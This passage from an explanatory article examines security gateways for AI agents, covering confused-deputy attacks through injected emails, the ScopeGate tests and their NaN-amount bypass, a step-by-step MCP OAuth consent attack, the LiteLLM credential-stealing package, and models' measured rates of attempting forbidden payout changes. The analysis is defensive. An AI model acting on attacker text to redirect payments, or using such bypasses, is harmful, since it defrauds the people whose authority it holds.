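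The policy decision takes very little time. In Kodathala's tests it took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while a call to the language model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. The 0.03 milliseconds covers only a check on the gateway's own machine. Kodathala cites a median of 53 milliseconds for another system that consults a registry in the cloud. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports that in a working product, scanning a call for sensitive data typically took 3.68 milliseconds and writing the audit record took 6.34. All the checks together accounted for well under 0.2% of the total time.

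How a gateway presents its tools can matter much more. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways for MCP tools. Four gave the model the full list of tools at the start, and three let it search for the tools it needed. The table shows the average time per task with GPT-5.4.

| Irrelevant tools added | Full list | Search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8 s | 30.1 s |
| 1,500 | 64.1 s | 38.7 s |

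Searching took extra steps, so it was slower when there were few tools. When gateways sent the full list, the model processed about 233,000 tokens (pieces of text) per turn with 1,500 irrelevant tools, compared with about 8,000 with no irrelevant ones. Zheng and colleagues ran each test only once, but the difference is large, and it doesn't depend on whether a gateway filters or delegates.

None of these measurements compares a gateway that executes calls with an otherwise identical one that only approves them, so the delay caused by delegation itself is unknown. It is probably too small to notice when the model chooses each call, because the model takes much longer than the gateway. But a script written by the agent can make many calls without waiting for the model. At 5 milliseconds of delay per call, 1,000 calls made one after another would take an extra 5 seconds.

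## When the gateway is misled or compromised

A gateway that holds Ana's credentials is a deputy in Hardy's sense, so an attacker who misleads the agent can use the gateway's authority without seeing a token. An attacker who takes over the gateway itself may get the tokens of everyone it serves.

### A permitted request for the wrong reason

Suppose an agent answers email for the shop on Ana's website. Through the gateway, the agent can issue refunds and change the bank account that receives the shop's income. An attacker poses as a customer requesting a refund and writes that the shop must switch to a new account before refunds can go through. If the model treats this as true, the agent sends the gateway a request to change the account. The gateway confirms that the agent may use this tool, attaches Ana's credential and makes the change.

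Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority and no way to determine which one applied to a file. The gateway has a similar problem. The agent works for Ana but reads text from strangers, and the tool call does not show whose words led to it.

Hardy considered having the compiler check the names of files and found no rule that worked. Users had good reasons to write to other directories, the sensitive directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and the billing file was not the only one that needed protection. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the method did not extend easily to things other than files. It would suit an AI agent even less, because a model misled by an attacker would have to specify whose authority it was using.

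Hardy's remedy, the capability, helps when the task is narrow. If Ana gives the agent only the right to refund order 1041, no email can make it change the bank account. But an agent that handles all the shop's refunds needs the right to refund any order.

### File rules and payment rules

A policy line such as `path-allow read /home/ana/report.txt` is enough to decide every request it covers. The viewer's reason for reading the file doesn't matter, because the viewer has no way to send the contents elsewhere. Whoever writes the policy only has to know which files the viewer needs.

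Payments are harder. A refund of $45 on order 1041 is correct if the parcel arrived broken and a loss to fraud if the customer made that up. The tool call is the same in both cases:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order": "1041", "amount": 45}}
```

Any rule based only on the call must therefore produce the same result for both. A gateway can also check the shop's records to confirm that the customer paid at least $45 and has not already had a refund. This limits the possible loss, but the records may not show what was in the parcel.

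The bank account is an easier case, because Ana can list the accounts she owns and the gateway can refuse any other. This only works if software compares the account number with the list.

### Frameworks that check the tool but not its arguments

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether popular software for building agents makes this comparison by default. The audit, published in June, covered fixed versions of the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes *capability gating*, which determines which tools an agent can use, from *per-call authorisation*, which determines whether a particular call may run with its arguments. "Capability" here means a tool, not a capability in Hardy's sense.

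All three products provided capability gating, and none authorised the argument values of each call by default. LangChain looks up the tool the model has named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. An attacker's account number would pass that check because it has the same form as a legitimate one. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer choose which actions to offer and restrict what the API key can do, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and other values the model supplies.

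The audit describes the frameworks' defaults. Products built on them may differ, because developers can add their own checks, including approval by a person. The audit also didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may perform further checks. Mellafe Zuvic does not classify the findings as vulnerabilities, because the frameworks' documented designs leave this decision to the developer.

The default matters because models do make such calls. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented the forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task, as in the email to Ana's shop. The 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Rates varied widely within both groups, and newer models may behave differently.

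### Tests of ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that allows a call only if it passes every test that applies to it:

```text
tool ∈ permitted tools
each restricted argument ∈ its allowed set
amount is a finite number, and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling
an idempotency key is present, if the tool requires one
```

An *idempotency key* is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request, so that the service doesn't pay twice. The operator writes the lists and ceilings, and no model output may influence them. Otherwise the email that supplied the attacker's account could also get that account added to the approved list.

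For a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed tool call in place of a misled model's output. It redirected a merchant's income to an attacker's account in a simulated payment system. LangChain's default code ran the call. ScopeGate refused the identical call, because the merchant's own account was the only one on the list. Further tests gave these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attacks, such as altered account names and unusual number formats | ScopeGate refused all 48 |
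| 40 attempts by a model that learned the reason for each refusal | 29 were unauthorised calls and ScopeGate refused them all; 9 were malformed and 2 were legitimate |
| 10 trials in which a model, Latam-GPT, tried to redirect a payout | ScopeGate refused all 10 |
| 10 legitimate calls | ScopeGate allowed all 10 |

The same person wrote the gate and the 48 attacks, so the attacks cover only what that person thought of. One attack still exposed a flaw in an early version of ScopeGate, which refused amounts greater than the ceiling. The attack used the special value NaN ("not a number") as the amount. Every such comparison with NaN is false, so the call passed. Mellafe Zuvic then changed the rule to require a finite number within the range.

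Ten legitimate calls are too few to show that ScopeGate rarely blocks legitimate work. If it wrongly refused a quarter of all legitimate calls, all ten would still get through about 6% of the time. A real shop would also have new suppliers and customers whose details are not yet on any list.

ScopeGate refuses the attacker's account because that account is not the single entry on its list. The harder case is a refund that is not owed but goes to an approved customer and is below the ceiling. ScopeGate would allow it because it satisfies every rule.

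### What "Delegation Without Trust" tested

An agent can also start *sub-agents* to do parts of its task, and each of them may need access. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker that narrows this access at every step. Suppose Ana lets her main agent read and create issues on GitHub, and it starts a sub-agent to summarise existing ones. The broker gives the sub-agent a new token that permits only reading:

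```text
sub-agent's authority ⊆ main agent's authority ⊆ authority granted by Ana
```

The broker signs each short-lived token and checks it on every tool call. A token works only for the process the broker issued it to, and only that process can ask the broker for a narrower one to pass on. The new token keeps all the restrictions of the old one. This takes about 160 lines of Python.

Dantuluri and Sundi tested four threats:

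- A confused deputy, meaning an agent misled into using its legitimate authority for an attacker.
- A stolen token that an attacker uses from somewhere else.
- An agent that hostile text leads to seek more access than its task needs.
- A hijacked sub-agent with access beyond its own part of the task.

For comparison, they wrote a runtime that gives every agent and tool the same broad token and lets the model decide what is allowed. All four attacks succeeded against this runtime, but the broker blocked them.

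| Measurement | Comparison runtime | Broker | Main reason for the broker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful threats | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Each attack needed access outside the token's limits |
| Forged tokens accepted | Not reported | 0 of 200,000 | A forger doesn't have the signing key |
| Actions open to a hijacked sub-agent, out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.5 on average | The sub-tasks in the test needed about that many |

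Most of these results follow from the setup. A runtime with one unrestricted token has to fail, and a random forgery has almost no chance of matching a signature. The figure of 1.5 depends on how large the researchers made the sub-tasks. They acknowledge this by stressing that the number of reachable actions doesn't grow with the system's size. The tests can still reveal programming mistakes, as the NaN attack did for ScopeGate. The broker withstood 11 direct attacks on its design, including attempts to use expired tokens and tokens derived from a revoked one.

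The broker only checks whether a call falls within the agent's grant, so it can stop a misled agent, or confused deputy, only when the attacker wants something outside that grant. If Ana's email agent may issue refunds, the broker allows a fraudulent refund. Dantuluri and Sundi's stated standard is that a hijacked agent can't exceed its delegated authority, but under that standard it can still misuse all of that authority.

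The experiment used no live model and did not connect the broker to any existing agent framework. Another test confirmed that a stolen token works if the thief can also pose as the process it belongs to. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not released the broker's code, so others can't repeat the tests. Their review of frameworks supports Mellafe Zuvic's audit. The researchers ran LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of the three limited a hijacked agent's calls by default.

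### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also has rules about confused deputies, but they address a different attack, one that exploits OAuth, the standard way for a user to let one service act for them at another. The user approves the request in a browser, and the requesting program receives a code it can exchange for a token.

Suppose an MCP server connects many agent programs to a calendar service. The calendar service knows the MCP server by a single identifier, whichever program is using it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on this arrangement:

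1. Ana connects her agent through the MCP server and approves access to her calendar. The calendar service stores a cookie in her browser to remember that she has approved this server.
2. An attacker registers a program with the MCP server and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send codes.
3. The attacker sends Ana a link that requests access for this program, and she clicks it.
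4. The calendar service recognises the cookie and skips the approval page.
5. The MCP server sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use Ana's calendar through the server.

The MCP server is the confused deputy because it uses the approval Ana gave for one program on behalf of another. *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the 28 July version of the Model Context Protocol specification, requires such a server to get the user's consent for each program that registers this way before contacting the other service. The same version discourages this form of registration, but servers that still support it remain exposed.

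Other rules restrict where a token can be used. A program requesting a token must name the MCP server the token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. A server that calls another service must use a separate token for that service and must not forward the one it received from the agent's program. Forwarding that token is called *token passthrough*.

If servers did forward tokens, an agent could use the same token to call the other service directly, bypassing the server's limits and logs. The other service might also treat the token as already checked by the MCP server, and its logs could record the wrong caller. An attacker who stole a token from one service could use it at any other service that accepted it.

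These rules don't apply everywhere. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorisation is optional, and servers that communicate with a local program through its standard input and output should not follow this procedure. Servers also fall short of the rules in practice. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues, who found that over 40% of 7,973 public MCP servers offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

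Even a server that follows every rule will carry out the email attacker's request, because Ana approved the agent's access, the token is meant for that server, and the agent is allowed to use the tool.

The ban on passthrough also has a drawback. Since a server can't forward the agent's token, it has to store its own token for each user at each service.

### The compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that routes requests to language models from many providers. It handles model requests more than tool calls, but it gathers secrets in the same way, because it needs a key for each provider. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages.

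LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the first version, 1.82.7, appeared on 24 March at 10:39 UTC with malicious code in the gateway's server program. The second, 1.82.8, also contained a file that ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM. The code searched environment variables and files for passwords and keys, including SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), database passwords and credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

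FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the attack. An MCP plugin in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, had automatically installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. If the code reached a *cluster*, a group of machines managed together with Kubernetes, it also tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install a backdoor on every machine.

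Accounts differ on how long the versions were available and how many times they were downloaded. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and over 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports another analyst's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two counts imply similar rates, roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so they differ mainly because they cover different periods. PyPI's timeline is probably more reliable, since PyPI carried out the quarantine.

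Hartman's CB4A draft estimates that the attackers took more than 300 GB of credentials affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI gives such a figure. Download counts don't show how many secrets the attackers obtained, because one machine may download a package repeatedly and some machines hold nothing valuable. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised.

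The attack did not affect the official Docker image, LiteLLM's own cloud service, or anyone who had *pinned* an earlier version, meaning they had told their software to install exactly that version. But a server that installed the malicious version would have exposed all the keys it could read, however well its rules restricted the agents.

The attackers got in through a similar weakness at LiteLLM itself. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the company's build system ran every step in one shared environment, with its long-lived publishing credentials stored as environment variables. One step ran Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, and installed whichever version was newest. The company believes a compromised version of Trivy read the credentials. It has since begun separating the steps and replacing the long-lived credentials with temporary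 ones.

A gateway's trusted computing base includes its own code, every package it installs, and the systems that build it. VotalAI's commercial product includes a gateway built on components such as LiteLLM, so the gateway's security depends partly on theirs.

### Narrower tokens

If a gateway holds only narrow, short-lived tokens, an attacker who steals one can do less with it. The Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends that an agent's program start with permission for low-risk operations, such as reading, and request more when a task needs it. The server should then name the permissions the new operation requires and related ones that programs often need with them, but not everything it offers. If it names none, the program requests every permission the server lists, and the user has to decide which to refuse.

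Token expiry does little against an attacker who remains inside the gateway, because the gateway can keep obtaining new tokens. Revoking a token may also take time to work. Hartman notes that some services cache earlier authorisation decisions and may accept a revoked token until they check again.

A narrow token doesn't prevent misuse of the permission it does grant. A token that allows only refunds is enough for a fraudulent refund.

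### Separating approval from the keys

In CB4A, the program that delivers credentials has to read the stored keys, although the program that makes decisions can't. Hartman rates a takeover of the delivery program as the draft's only critical threat, and calls the moment when a real credential is in its memory "irreducible" for the recommended model. Malicious code like LiteLLM's, running inside the delivery program, could copy each credential as it passed through.

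The draft suggests placing *canary* credentials in the store. No legitimate program uses them, so any attempt to use one raises an alarm. This can reveal a thief who copies every credential, but not one who copies only those in normal use.

Separation also doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. If hostile text leads an agent to make an ordinary-looking request, the decision point approves it and the delivery point supplies the access. CB4A can refer unusual requests to a person, but people who receive many harmless requests may start approving them without reading them. Hartman proposes limiting how many requests an agent can send and occasionally sending test requests to check that the approver is paying attention. He accepts that technical measures can't fully solve this problem.

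### Checking sequences of calls

Two permitted calls can also do harm together. An agent that may read confidential documents and send email can leak a document without making a forbidden call. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that records what an agent has done in a session and blocks prohibited combinations, such as reading a document and then sending something outside the company. The user's task also comes with a declaration of the actions and resources it should involve.

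Muruaga tested the combination rules on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents, and assumed that the model always obeyed the attacker. The rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list of prohibited pairs, 39.9% of these attacks succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on the list being complete. Of the 510 attacks meant to cause harm directly, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, because each needed only one call that the agent was allowed to make.

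Another test added the check against the declared task and used AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. Only 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same kind of action as the user, most often to create a calendar event during a task that already allowed changes. The gateway could not distinguish the attacker's event from the user's.

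These checks also blocked legitimate work. Agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks with the checks on, or 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person could approve some refused calls. An attacker can get around the combination rules by reading the document in one session and sending it in another, because the gateway's memory covers only one session.

### Tracking where arguments came from

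A gateway could also check where each value in a call came from. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate confused deputy attacks to *information-flow integrity*, the property that untrusted data can't influence what should depend only on trusted data. In the attack on Ana's shop, the new account number came from a stranger's email. If the software had kept a label showing that origin attached to the number, the gateway could have refused to use it as a payout account.

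Dantuluri and Sundi describe several such systems. CaMeL derives a plan from the user's request alone, holds the agent to it, and tags the data that passes through. FIDES labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, and enforces rules about those labels outside the model. PAuth lets a server verify that an argument legitimately came from the task the user requested. All three require the software around the model to preserve this information from the time the data arrives until the tool call, which ordinary tool calls don't do.

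Labels are most useful when the correct value should never come from a stranger, as with Ana's own bank account. But a new supplier's account number normally arrives on the supplier's invoice, so a strict rule would block the payment until someone confirmed the number. In the refund example, the order number and the complaint both come from the customer, so an honest claim and a false one would have the same labels.
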